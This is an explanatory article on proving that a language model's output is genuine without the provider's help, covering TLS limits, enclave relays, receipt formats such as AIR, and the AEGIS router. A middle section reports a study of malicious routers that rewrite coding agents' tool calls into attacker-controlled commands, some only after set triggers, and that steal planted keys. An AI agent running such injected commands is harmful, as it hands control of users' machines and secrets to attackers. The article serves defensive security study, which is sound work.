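# Attesting AI model outputs without provider cooperation: trusted hardware and intermediary proxies

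## What an attestation of a model's output has to prove

An attestation of a model's output is evidence that a particular text came from a particular AI service, in a form that someone other than the user can check. Most people use large language models by sending requests over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model, and getting text back. Attestation is needed because providers do not normally sign that text, so a user can edit it without leaving a trace.

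Engineers have tried to close this gap without the provider's help in two main ways. Some pass the traffic through a hardware-isolated program whose code outsiders can check. Others have a third party, called a notary, take part in the connection and sign a statement about it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two fields, treats both as oracles, blockchain developers' term for systems that supply authenticated outside data to their programs.

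A 2024 hoax illustrates the kind of dispute at issue. On June 18, a post on X that appeared to expose a Russian troll went viral. It looked like an error message from an account that had run out of credits for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and it included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration. According to OpenAI's case study, *Hoax* (2024), someone had apparently written the message by hand, since its code was malformed and the model's name was wrong. But the same X account had earlier posted replies that OpenAI's models had generated. OpenAI could investigate the account behind those replies. Everyone else had only a screenshot and the company's word, and would have had even less to go on if the forger had written valid code.

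Courts can rely on testimony to authenticate a screenshot of messages. The UNC School of Government's *Authentication and Admissibility of Digital Evidence Manuscript* (2026) describes the usual routine: a witness testifies that they made the screenshot and that it is accurate, and the next step is to show who wrote the messages. This works when there is a witness to question. But the relying party (whoever must be convinced that an output is authentic) may be a stranger reading a published log, or a program that releases a payment when a model gives a certain answer.

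### Why a recording of the connection settles nothing

A user accused of editing a model's output might offer the recorded network traffic instead. That traffic is sent over TLS, the protocol that encrypts and authenticates what passes between a client and a web server. The server proves its identity with a certificate, but the recording does not prove what the model wrote, because the server does not sign the part of the session that contains the output.

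*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the handshake that opens a TLS 1.3 connection. The client picks a secret x and sends the public value X = g^x. The server picks a secret y and sends Y = g^y. Both can now compute g^(xy), but an eavesdropper who sees only X and Y cannot. The server signs the handshake transcript, including X and Y, with the private key that matches its certificate. Both sides then derive their traffic keys from g^(xy) and the transcript. The server does not sign the requests and answers that follow, so only the symmetric traffic keys protect them.

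Anyone who can check a message with a symmetric key can also make one. The server uses such a key to encrypt its answer and compute a short authentication tag, and the client needs the same key to decrypt the answer and check the tag. The client can therefore take a different text, such as the same answer with the word "not" removed, encrypt it and compute a tag for it under that key, and put the result into the recording in place of the original. A relying party who receives the recording and the keys will still find a genuine certificate, a valid handshake signature and a correct tag on every record. The signature proves only that the server took part in a handshake with those key shares, not what the server sent afterwards.

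*PDFS* (2018), a design for feeding data to blockchain programs, states the general rule that TLS does not provide non-repudiation, so neither side can prove to a third party what content passed between them. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless*, an essay from a project that builds witnessed connections, equates a session that the user ran alone with a screenshot. It adds that no cryptography applied after the session can make up for the lack of a witness during it. Any remedy must therefore operate during the session and keep the user from holding the whole key k. Allen and colleagues make the point about the key for every oracle construction they review.

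### Signing one's own transcript

The user's own software could sign the conversation. A small program between the user and the model generates a key pair for each conversation and signs the prompt. It then signs the answer together with the prompt's signature, and continues this way so that each signature covers the one before it. A checker starts from the single opening prompt, verifies every signed turn, and rejects the record if a turn refers to a missing predecessor. Changing one word in the third turn invalidates that turn's signature, and a forger without the key cannot produce a valid replacement.

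Signing a model's output does solve a different problem. Many services let a user edit earlier turns before sending the conversation back, so that the model continues from statements it never generated. A service could detect these edits by signing each turn with a key the user can't access.

The signature chain fails as evidence for a stranger because the program signs whatever text reaches it. A user who controls the program can write both halves of the conversation and get a valid chain of signatures. Destroying the key afterwards prevents later changes, but the text may already have been false when it was signed. If the user also lodges the final signature with an outside timestamping service, the relying party learns that the holder of a certain key had committed to a certain text by a certain date. That can help settle a dispute over who wrote what first, but it is not evidence that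 a model wrote any of the text.

Moving the signing program to someone else's machine only shifts the relying party's trust to the operator, meaning whoever runs the machine or service between the user and the provider. To rely less on the operator's honesty, the relying party needs a way to know which program the operator is running.

### Five different claims

People who call a model's output "verified" may be making any of five claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

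Origin is the claim that an output came unaltered from a given provider's server. The claim must also cover the request, because a genuine "yes" can't be interpreted without the question it answered. Many systems therefore issue a receipt, a signed record that binds one request to one response.

Model identity is the claim that a particular set of weights and settings produced the output. Users tend to infer it from the output's origin, which is unsafe because a provider could change what runs behind the same address. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which computation ran, lists possible changes: a smaller model under heavy load, a compressed copy of the weights, a truncated context window, a cheaper system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text), or a stored answer to a similar request.

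Proof that an answer came from a provider's server does not show which model produced it or whether that model was limited, as a case from June 2026 illustrates. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had covertly limited the use of its new model for AI research. A day later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the practice as a silent switch to a less capable model, which the company had disclosed in a 319-page safety document and now promised to make visible. Proof of origin would not have helped a user detect either a limit or a switch, or tell the two apart, because the answer came from Anthropic's server in both cases. A signature from the provider would not have helped either. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the responses of model services, expressly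 does not guarantee that specific weights produced an output or that no hidden prompt exists.

Completeness is the claim that nothing relevant is missing. In November 2025 OpenAI, responding to a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, said the complaint had included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". Such an objection can be valid even if every quoted message is authentic. A user can also ask a model the same question twenty times and publish only the answer that suits them. All twenty receipts are genuine, but the reader sees only one. A program that issues receipts can number them so that gaps show, but it cannot detect questions the user sent by another route.

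Freshness is the claim that the answer is new. An operator could save money by returning last month's answer to the same question, with its valid signature. The usual defence is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the relying party chooses and the signer must include. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document on how one system can check the state of another, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues also describe signed timestamps, and identifiers that a central distributor sends out at intervals. They note that many enclaves have access only to an outside clock, which they cannot trust, and that a signer may sign a value long after it was generated. An operator could therefore get a new nonce signed with an old answer unless the same program fetches the answer and signs it.

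The last claim is that the output is true, which attestation cannot directly prove. In an example from Allen and colleagues, an oracle can ensure that a report of rain in New York came from www.trustyweather.com, but not that it is raining. They add that a source's reputation is often a good proxy for the accuracy of its data. The proxy is weaker for language models, because a model that is usually right can still state an error confidently, and an attestation will certify that output just as it would a correct one.

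### Who might cheat

The claims matter differently depending on whom the relying party distrusts.

| Situation | Relying party | Who might cheat | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user publishes a transcript | Readers | The user | Edits or invents the answer |
| A user reaches many models through one router, a service that passes requests on to providers | The user | The router's operator | Rewrites the answer, or sends the request to a cheaper model |
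| A customer pays for a named model | The customer | The provider | Runs a smaller or compressed model |
| A program signs receipts inside protected hardware | Anyone who accepts the receipts | The hardware's owner | Extracts the signing key and forges receipts |

A direct TLS connection to the provider protects the user from a dishonest router, but it doesn't protect readers of the transcript. One person can also fill several of these roles. A researcher who publishes a model's answers and runs the signing program on an office machine is the user, operator and hardware owner. The protection then has to hold against someone who has physical access to the machine and plenty of time to tamper with it.

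### Enclaves, measurements and hardware attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing the code and data inside. Normally an operating system can inspect every program that runs on it, and so can the hypervisor, the layer beneath that divides one computer into several virtual ones. According to Allen and colleagues, enclaves provide isolation, which keeps out the operating system and hypervisor, and remote attestation, which lets someone on a different machine check signed evidence that ties the isolated program's output to its code.

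Amazon's cloud service, AWS, documents its Nitro Enclaves in enough detail that they can serve as an example. Suppose an operator writes a small relay program that runs inside an enclave. It takes a user's question, forwards it to a provider over TLS, and returns the answer with a signature.

The operator first packs the program and a Linux kernel into an image file. The build tool then prints several hashes of the image, which are fixed-length fingerprints that change if any part of their input changes. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists the hashes for a sample application called hello-world. The hash of the whole image, PCR0, has 96 hexadecimal digits and begins 7fb5c55b, and the kernel and the application have separate hashes. Such hashes are the enclave's measurement. If the relay operator adds a line that turns "approved" into "denied", PCR0 changes.

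Nobody can read a program from its hash, so the operator publishes the source code, and the relying party or an auditor it trusts rebuilds the program and compares the hashes. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source yields the same image byte for byte on any suitable machine. Ordinary build tools often write the current time or a local file path into their output, so two builds of the same source can have different hashes. Someone also has to read the source, because a relay whose published code tampers with answers would also produce matching hashes.

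When the enclave starts, the relay generates a key pair inside it and requests an attestation document from the hypervisor. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* lists the document's contents: the time in milliseconds, the PCR values, a certificate for the key that signs the document, and three optional fields for a public key, a nonce and any other data. The relay fills in its public key and the relying party's nonce. Because the hypervisor supplies the PCR values, the operator cannot invent them. The hypervisor then signs the document with a key whose certificate chain ends in a root certificate that Amazon publishes.

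AWS breaks the validation of this document into four steps: decode it, extract the contents, verify the chain of certificates, and verify the signature. These steps show only that Amazon's system issued the document for some enclave. The relying party still has to check the nonce and compare the PCR values with those from the rebuilt image, which Birkholz and colleagues call reference values. The comparison is easy to neglect, but without it a relying party could accept a document from an enclave that the operator started in debug mode. The PCR values in such a document are all zeros, and AWS warns that it can't be used for attestation.

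The relay then opens a TLS connection to the provider and keeps the traffic keys in enclave memory, so neither the user nor the operator can obtain them to carry out the forgery described earlier. The relay must also verify that it is connected to the real provider. For enclaves that connect to an outside service, AWS says to build that service's certificates into the image, so that the measurement covers them. If the operator could supply the relay's list of trusted certificates from outside, it could pose as the provider and dictate the answers.

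Finally, the relay uses its private key to sign the question and answer together. The relying party then checks that the signature matches a public key, that this key appears in an attestation document, and that the measurement in the document matches source code anyone can read.

### Tying the connection to the enclave

The user's connection to the relay is a separate weak point. Suppose an attacker sets up a server between the two, passes the user's nonce to the genuine enclave and returns the fresh attestation document. Every check on the document succeeds, but the user is still connected to the attacker. Gu and colleagues call this an endpoint-substitution relay. The attacker reads the request, forwards it to the real service and returns the real result, so nothing looks wrong. Their paper is concerned with confidentiality, but the attacker could also alter an answer on its way back,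 unless the user checks a signature on the answer itself.

The defence is to include in the attestation something that only the right endpoint can use. In RA-TLS, the enclave generates its own TLS key and the hardware evidence covers that key, typically through a self-signed certificate. The user then checks that the server used the same key in the handshake. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for countering physical attacks on enclaves, similarly distinguishes robust designs, which bind session data such as the server's certificate into the attestation, from weak ones, which bind only a nonce. An attacker needs a leaked private key to defeat a robust design.

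Gu and colleagues consider even that too much exposure, since anyone who steals a long-lived key can impersonate the enclave on ordinary hardware for as long as verifiers accept the evidence for that key. Their system, TLSLatch, instead attests the server's temporary key share in each session.

All of this depends on trusting the party that signs the evidence. In the Nitro example, Amazon owns the machines, runs the hypervisor and holds the root key, so the arrangement constrains the operator, but Amazon itself must still be trusted. With enclaves built into Intel or AMD processors, the operator may own the machine, and Birkholz and colleagues observe that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract its attestation keys. Allen and colleagues write that the designs now common in servers defend against hostile software but sacrifice resistance to physical attack for speed. The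 TEE.fail attack exploits this weakness by tapping the memory bus. Allen and colleagues also note that nothing in the protocol stops a chip maker from colluding with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake enclave.

### What "without provider cooperation" means

A system works without provider cooperation if the provider changes nothing and sees an ordinary customer, whose requests arrive over standard TLS under a normal account. The provider installs no software, signs no responses and need not know that anyone is collecting evidence. TLS-N does not meet this definition because it modifies TLS so that the server signs the data it sends. Allen and colleagues set it aside in their comparison because every website would have to upgrade before TLS-N was useful.

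This independence makes such systems deployable today, but it also limits what they can prove. A relay or notary observes only the traffic entering and leaving the provider's server. It can support a claim about where an output came from, and with nonces and numbered receipts it can provide some evidence that the traffic passing through it is fresh and complete. Customers can't see the weights, hidden instructions or any stored answers behind the server, so supporting a claim about the model's identity requires either the provider's participation or a model that someone else can run.

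## Enclave gateways that sign receipts: Town Crier and OpenGradient

Town Crier, first described in 2016, is a relay of this kind that researchers built several years before anyone needed one for language models. It supplied data from ordinary websites to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money. A smart contract can't open a web page, so one that insures travellers against flight delays needs someone to report whether the plane was late, and that person may have a stake in the payout. Hacking Distributed (2017), which announced Town Crier's public launch, attributed the integrity of its data to Intel SGX, a type of enclave built into Intel processors.

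The insurance contract sent its query, such as a flight number and a date, to a Town Crier contract on the blockchain. Software on an ordinary server passed the query into the enclave. A small web client in the enclave connected to the website over TLS, as an ordinary visitor would, checked the site's certificate and extracted the answer. The server's operator carried only encrypted traffic, so it could block an answer but not change one. The enclave then signed the result with a private key it had generated, and the Town Crier contract checked the signature before passing the result on.

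Checking the hardware attestation on the blockchain for every answer would have cost too much, so users checked it once, off the chain. The contract stored only the matching public key.

The receipt matters more for a language model's answer than for a flight time. Anyone who doubts a flight time can usually look it up elsewhere, but a model asked the same question again may well give a different answer.

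### One request through OpenGradient's gateway

OpenGradient, a network that sells access to AI models for cryptocurrency, applies Town Crier's idea to commercial models. Its gateway runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave and forwards requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and ByteDance, among others.

When the gateway starts, it generates an RSA key pair for signing. The operator then supplies its own API keys, the passwords that identify it to each provider as a paying customer. According to OpenGradient, the gateway accepts these keys once, and only from the host machine, to keep them out of the published image.

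The gateway must next join a public registry, which is a smart contract. According to OpenGradient's *Verifiable LLM Execution*, the registry verifies the AWS attestation document, compares three PCR values with an approved list, and confirms that the document contains hashes of the gateway's signing key and TLS certificate. It then publishes the key and certificate. Town Crier's users had to do the equivalent work themselves.

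Suppose a user wants GPT-5 to summarise a contract. The user's software picks a gateway from the registry and connects to it. It accepts only the published certificate, which prevents the endpoint-substitution attack. It then sends the model's name, the messages, settings such as temperature, and a small payment.

Inside the enclave, the gateway chooses a provider based on the model's name. It formats the request for OpenAI using LangChain, an open-source library that gives many providers' models a common interface. The gateway sends the request over TLS with the operator's API key, and OpenAI answers it as it would any customer's. Since a Nitro Enclave has no network connection of its own, the encrypted traffic passes through a bridge program on the operator's machine.

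The gateway now computes the receipt, for which OpenGradient gives this formula:

- request hash = keccak256(the request, written as JSON with its fields in sorted order)
- output hash = keccak256(the content of the answer)
- m = keccak256(request hash ‖ output hash ‖ timestamp)
- signature = RSA-PSS-SHA256(private signing key, m)

keccak256 is Ethereum's hash function, and ‖ joins values end to end. The user receives the answer, the two hashes, the timestamp, the signature and an identifier for the signing key.

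### What a stranger has to check

OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* lists four checks that its client software makes: recompute the request hash, recompute the output hash, match the key identifier to the registry, and verify the signature. These are enough for a user who trusts the registry. A stranger who trusts neither the user nor OpenGradient has more to do:

1. Obtain the complete request, including the model name, settings and every message, and recompute its hash.
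2. Recompute the output hash from the published answer.
3. Combine both hashes with the timestamp and verify the signature.
4. Find the signing key's hash in an AWS attestation document, and verify that document back to Amazon's root certificate.
5. Rebuild the enclave image from its source code and compare the PCR values.
6. Read the source, or rely on an auditor who has, to confirm that the gateway contacts the real provider and signs what it receives.
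7. Decide whether the timestamp is plausible and recent enough.

The first check catches a dishonest user as well as a dishonest operator. A user could publish a model's startling answer and leave out the system prompt that told the model to give it. The request hash covers the system prompt, so a request without it won't match.

OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* web page lets anyone do part of this work in a browser. It takes the receipt's fields, along with the public key from the registry. Entering the actual request and answer is optional, but a visitor who leaves them out learns only that a registered enclave signed some pair of hashes, which may belong to a different conversation.

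The fifth check may be the hardest in practice. OpenGradient's project overview states that anyone must be able to build the image and get the same PCR values, but its README warns that people who build and run their own image will get different values. If a careful rebuild doesn't match, a stranger can learn little about the running gateway from the published source.

OpenGradient has also moved some of the checking from the user's client to the registry. An earlier version of OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference*, from June 2026, described a client that verified the AWS document, compared the PCR values with the approved list, and rejected a timestamp too far from the current time. By November the client read its keys from the registry, which validates the document only when a gateway joins. The client is now simpler, but its user has to trust that the registry validated the document correctly.

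The blockchain record is a limited substitute for these checks. By default, OpenGradient posts the hashes of many requests together, and the blockchain does not currently verify the individual signatures in that mode. Users can instead post nothing, or publish the full text of a request and answer. Publishing the full text is useful in a dispute over what an automated agent did, but unsuitable for a confidential contract.

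A user who wants a receipt to persuade people months later should save the request, answer, receipt and attestation document together, and record which version of the source code produced the measurement. The gateway generates a new key when it restarts, so its live attestation address will eventually return a document for a different key.

### Four ways an operator might cheat

The operator's simplest attack is to edit the answer. If the operator does this after the gateway has signed it, the answer no longer matches the signed output hash. Editing it earlier would require the traffic keys, which stay inside the enclave.

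The operator could instead impersonate the provider by redirecting a connection meant for OpenAI to a server the operator controls. A properly written gateway would reject that server's certificate. But the receipt contains neither the provider's certificate nor any other trace of the connection, so a third party has to infer from the source code that the gateway checked the certificate.

OpenGradient's README and project overview do not explain how the gateway validates these certificates, so an auditor would have to check the code. The auditor should also examine anything the operator can supply after launch. API keys do not let the operator dictate answers, but a setting that changed the provider's address would do so without changing the measurement.

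Changing the enclave program changes its measurement, and the registry would reject a gateway whose PCR values were not on its list. OpenGradient argues that this removes any single point of trust, because every validator on its blockchain repeats the same checks. This protects against a forged attestation document, but only admin accounts can register gateways, and an admin process decides which measurements to approve. If the administrators approved a dishonest program, every validator would find it on the list and accept it. The stranger can guard against this by reading the source and rebuilding the program.

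The last attack is to alter the prompt. An operator between the user and the enclave can't do this unnoticed, because the connection ends inside the enclave and a changed request would produce a different hash. Outgoing requests are less well protected, because the receipt records the request that the gateway received, not the one it sent to the provider.

### Why changing the request weakens the receipt

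OpenGradient's gateway can change the user's request before forwarding it to the provider, and can change the provider's answer before returning it. The receipt covers the request as the user sent it and the answer as the user received it. If the gateway changes neither, the receipt directly links the user's question to the provider's answer. Otherwise, a relying party has to understand what the gateway does to both before drawing that conclusion.

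LangChain makes T fairly complicated, since each provider expects a different format and supports different options. For instance, a user can ask for a web search with any model, but the gateway ignores that option for providers with no search of their own, such as ByteDance. The answer then comes back without a search, and the receipt doesn't record the omission. This is not dishonest, and the measurement covers the code responsible, but the auditor has to read a translation layer and its dependencies. A gateway that forwarded each request unchanged would need much less code.

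A more detailed receipt can narrow the gap. Phala, a company that runs a similar gateway, keeps an ordered log for each response. In July 2026, Phala's *Receipts and Sessions* listed separate hashes for the request received, the request forwarded, the provider's response before processing, and the final response. A stranger who has the forwarded text can then see what the gateway changed. But the gateway writes these entries itself, as Phala acknowledges about its record of the upstream service, so the stranger must still trust the measured program to log events correctly.

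Rewriting outside the enclave causes more trouble. NanoGPT resells models served through RedPill, a gateway that runs on Intel TDX, Intel's technology for isolating whole virtual machines. RedPill signs receipts, but NanoGPT adapts each request before passing it to RedPill and normally rebuilds non-streamed replies. The customer's copies therefore don't match the receipt, even when nobody has cheated.

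NanoGPT's remedy is an "exact mode" that returns RedPill's reply byte for byte. In this mode, NanoGPT doesn't repair malformed tool calls, retry empty replies or switch to another provider after a failure. The receipt still covers the request as NanoGPT adapted it rather than the customer's original. In NanoGPT's tests, RedPill's receipts disappeared within a day, so a customer who might need one has to download it promptly.

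### The Attested Inference Receipt draft

OpenGradient and Phala use different receipt formats, so a checker written for one can't read the other. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An AIR receipt describes one request to one model. It has sixteen required fields and two optional ones, and is usually smaller than a kilobyte. The draft supports AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX.

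Its most useful contribution may be classifying the fields by how far anyone can check them. The signature proves only that the program in the enclave reported a value.

| What a relying party can do | Fields |
|---|---|
| Recompute the value, or compare it with something it already holds | Request hash, response hash, model hash, a nonce it chose itself |
| Compare the value with a validated attestation document | Hash of that document, enclave measurements |
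| Take the program's word for it | Issuer, time, receipt identifier, model name and version, policy version, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode |

The last group can support little. For example, a program marks its receipts with a security mode, either "production" or "evaluation". The draft lets a verifier reject receipts marked "evaluation" but forbids it to give any weight to "production", because a dishonest program would write that too.

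An AIR receipt includes the hardware attestation document only as a hash, so the verifier must obtain the document, validate it, find the signing key in it, match every measurement in the receipt, and decide whether those measurements are acceptable. A verifier that checks only the receipt's format and signature must not describe the result as proof that an enclave was involved. Even the full procedure doesn't establish when a particular answer was generated, since enclaves typically obtain their attestation at start-up. OpenGradient's receipts have the same limitation.

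The format also suits gateways poorly. Tsyrulnikov designed it for a program that loads the model inside the enclave, and it requires a hash of the model's files. A gateway to GPT-5 never has those files, so it can't compute the hash. The format has no field for the request that a gateway forwards to a provider, and verifiers must reject receipts with extra fields. Gateways such as OpenGradient's would need a different version of the standard.

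AIR is still some way from being a standard. Tsyrulnikov published the second revision on July 5, 2026, and it expires on January 6, 2027 unless he replaces it. The IETF classes it as work in progress. He has also filed a patent disclosure on the format with the IETF, in which he tells prospective licensees to email him. AIR also has competitors. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), an IETF draft from August, cites it alongside other proposals for signed receipts.

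### What the provider must still tolerate

A gateway doesn't need the provider's help, but it stops working if the provider stops answering its requests. OpenGradient's users all share the operator's accounts, so OpenAI or Anthropic sees one customer sending requests on unrelated subjects from an Amazon data centre, and doesn't learn the users' identities or network addresses.

This is good for privacy, but it makes abuse harder to police. In the 2024 troll hoax, OpenAI could investigate the account behind the earlier replies. If those replies had come through a shared gateway, the investigation would have led to the gateway operator's account, and suspending it would have cut off all the gateway's other users.

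Providers can see which account is paying, and one that knows who owns the account can identify the traffic, although OpenGradient maintains that providers can't see its routing. The provider could revoke the API keys, refuse connections from the gateway's addresses, or use its contract to forbid customers from serving outsiders through their accounts. Attestation doesn't prevent any of these. The provider could also keep answering but give that account a cheaper model, and the receipts would still be valid.

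A researcher who wants evidence for a single study can avoid sharing an account by running the gateway on a rented AWS machine with a personal API key. The provider then sees one customer using a cloud server. As the operator, the researcher has an obvious motive to cheat, but the measurement constrains a researcher as much as it would a company. Only OpenGradient's administrators can add gateways to the registry, so the researcher would have to publish the AWS attestation document with the receipts, and readers would have to check it themselves.

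## Sealing a router that could rewrite answers: AEGIS

A router's operator receives each answer before the user does and can change it. A changed contract summary might only mislead a reader, but changes are more dangerous with coding agents, which are programs that let a model do software work on the user's computer. For each action, the model outputs a tool call, a structured message that can contain a shell command, and the agent carries it out. Anyone who can rewrite the tool call can therefore run commands on the user's machine.

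In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for routers that do this. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the paper, they opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code could do no harm. They gave the agent tasks that normally involve shell commands, package installations and file changes, and executed every tool call that came back while watching for unexpected network connections, files and processes. A second agent reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers counted a router as malicious only if it had turned a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

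Nine routers did so, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones attacked only under certain conditions. One waited until after a user's first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the user was working on a Rust or Go project and had let the agent run commands without asking for approval. A trial of 50 or fewer requests would have missed the first attack, and a trial with a Python project would have missed the second.

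The researchers also sent planted secrets through the routers, including AWS keys whose use they could monitor and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. Someone later used AWS keys sent through 17 of the free routers, and someone emptied the wallet after its key passed through a free router.

These counts don't give a rate for routers in general. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers sampled grey markets, where trouble is most likely, and that one malicious router among 28 paid ones is too small a result to generalise from. It also warns against blaming the tested router for every stolen key. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, a request may pass through several routers, each of which can read it, and the user chooses only the first.

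A second experiment showed how easily honest users can end up on such a path. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon flowed through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text, and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions the agent was already running commands without approval, so an attacker would not have needed an elaborate trigger.

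### Why the user's own software can't solve this

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can install without help from the router or the provider. An allowlist blocks commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A log keeps a copy of what the user sent and received. The researchers tested these defences against rewritten commands, packages swapped for malicious ones with similar names ("reqeusts" for "requests"), and attacks that activate only when a trigger condition is met.

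| Defence | Rewritten commands | Lookalike packages | Triggered attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The allowlist's perfect score came from synthetic attacks that made no attempt to evade it. When the attacker put the malicious file on an approved domain, or planted a script for a harmless-looking command to run later, every sample got through. The share of attacks that screening catches also depends on how many false alarms a user will tolerate. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of rewritten commands and almost none of the lookalike packages. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) later found in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*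 that four coding agents blocked none of the injected tool calls unaided, while allowlists stopped 31% to 44% and a separate reviewing model stopped 39% to 64%.

All these defences rely on how a command looks, because the user has no copy of the provider's answer to compare it with. They can therefore miss a rewrite that looks like something the model might have sent. They also don't stop a router from stealing secrets in the user's requests, since reading them leaves no trace in the answers. Liu and colleagues would like providers to sign their responses, which would expose rewritten commands but wouldn't stop a router from reading secrets. They knew of no major provider that signed its responses.

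### Splitting the router in two

All of these attacks depend on the operator's access to unencrypted text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a router designed to remove that access. The operator still recognises customers, chooses which of its provider accounts to use, and handles billing on the host, an ordinary server that AEGIS treats as hostile. The text goes through a small program in an AWS Nitro Enclave. Another small program, the sidecar, runs on the user's computer between the agent and the network and checks whether the enclave is trustworthy.

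The host and the enclave have to exchange information because only the host tracks who has paid and which account has room for another request. AEGIS limits this exchange to eighteen fields in two calls, one before the request goes out and one after the answer is complete.

| Path | What it carries | What AEGIS keeps off it |
|---|---|---|
| Sidecar to enclave | The request, once the sidecar has verified the enclave | Any request text before then |
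| Enclave to host | The customer's router password, labels for the model and session, accounts that failed, token counts, timing | Prompts, answers and tool calls |
| Host to enclave | Names of the provider, account and endpoint, and the provider's API key | Network addresses, instructions for changing the text |
| Enclave to provider | The unchanged request, the API key, approved headers | The customer's router password |

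Xie and colleagues could have put the whole router in the enclave, but then every change to billing or scheduling would have produced a new measurement, and the relying party would have had to audit an entire application. Leaving the text on the host and attesting some other component would have been even easier, but it would not have protected against these attacks.

### From published source to a trusted measurement

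Before anyone uses AEGIS, the operator publishes the relay's source code, the instructions for building it and the resulting measurement. The operator signs all three and enters them in a public transparency log, where anyone can check that existing entries haven't been changed or removed. The sidecar rejects any measurement that isn't in the log, which makes it hard to secretly prepare a dishonest version for a single customer.

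The client then audits the release. Someone reads the source, or has a coding agent read it, to confirm that the program passes text through unchanged and reveals nothing to the host. The client's software checks the operator's signature and the log entry, rebuilds the program, and compares the measurement with the published one. If they match, the sidecar pins the measurement, meaning it will accept no other.

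A client who doesn't want to rebuild anything can accept measurements signed by a key it already trusts, but this brings back some of the trust in another party that AEGIS was meant to remove. The sidecar can detect changes to the log's history between its own visits, but only outside monitors who compare the histories they receive can detect a log that shows different users different histories.

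These steps establish which program the user wants to talk to. At the start of each session, the sidecar checks whether it is connected to that program. It validates an AWS attestation document made with a fresh nonce and compares the document's measurement with the pinned one. The document also contains a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate, and the sidecar confirms that the current connection uses that certificate, which defeats the endpoint-substitution attack.

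### Checking before sending

If any of these checks fails, the sidecar sends nothing. Xie and colleagues consider checking before sending the most important decision in the design. A user who checks an attestation after receiving an answer may discover that the enclave was fake, but by then the operator has the prompt and any passwords in it.

The AEGIS paper groups OpenGradient's gateway with systems that check afterwards, because its users verify a signature on the finished answer. This is a little harsh, since the current OpenGradient client also checks the gateway's certificate before sending a request. But the client relies on the registry to check the attestation, whereas AEGIS's sidecar checks it for every session.

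The order also matters for answers, because providers usually stream a long answer in small pieces, and an agent may start on a tool call before the last piece arrives. A signature over the whole answer would come too late to stop that call. AEGIS sends each piece through the TLS session that the sidecar has already tied to the enclave, so the sidecar can detect tampering piece by piece.

The sidecar verifies the enclave once per session rather than on every request. If the enclave restarts, it presents a new certificate, so the connection fails and the sidecar has to verify the enclave again. In a test, Xie and colleagues switched certificates after a successful check. The sidecar rejected the new one during the TLS handshake, before the replacement server had handled any request.

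### Copying every byte to a fixed address

The program in the enclave removes the customer's router password from each request, adds the provider's API key, drops any header that isn't on an approved list, and forwards the request's body unchanged. It also returns the answer unchanged.

Unlike OpenGradient's gateway, AEGIS therefore has no translation layer for an auditor to study. This makes it less convenient, because the user's software must write each request in the receiving provider's format.

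Copying the body also stops the operator from switching models by editing the request. In one test, Xie and colleagues had the host label a request with a different model from the one named in its body. The provider still received the original body, which named the model the user had chosen.

The host can't send the text to an address of its own either. It names a provider and an endpoint, and the enclave looks up the address in a table inside the measured program. If the name isn't in the table, the request fails. If the provider's server responds with a redirect, the enclave returns it to the client without following it. The prototype's table had three entries, so the host's choice of destination could convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per request.

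When a provider account fails, the enclave can request another from the host, but only until the first byte of an answer has reached the client. After that it never retries, because a retry could join the beginning of one answer to the end of another. The enclave forwards the end-of-stream marker only after the provider has finished, so the client can tell when someone has cut an answer short.

### What the faithful-relay theorem guarantees

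Xie and colleagues prove that a hostile host can hardly ever change a request or an answer without the client noticing. Let b be the request that the client submits and b′ the one that the provider receives. Let r be the provider's answer and r′ the one that the client accepts. Then

Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r] ≤ ε(execution) + ε(client channel) + ε(provider channel)

The first term is the probability that the host makes the enclave deviate from its program. The other two are the probabilities that the host breaks the encrypted connection between client and enclave, or between enclave and provider. Cryptographers expect all three to be negligible if the hardware and the encryption are sound.

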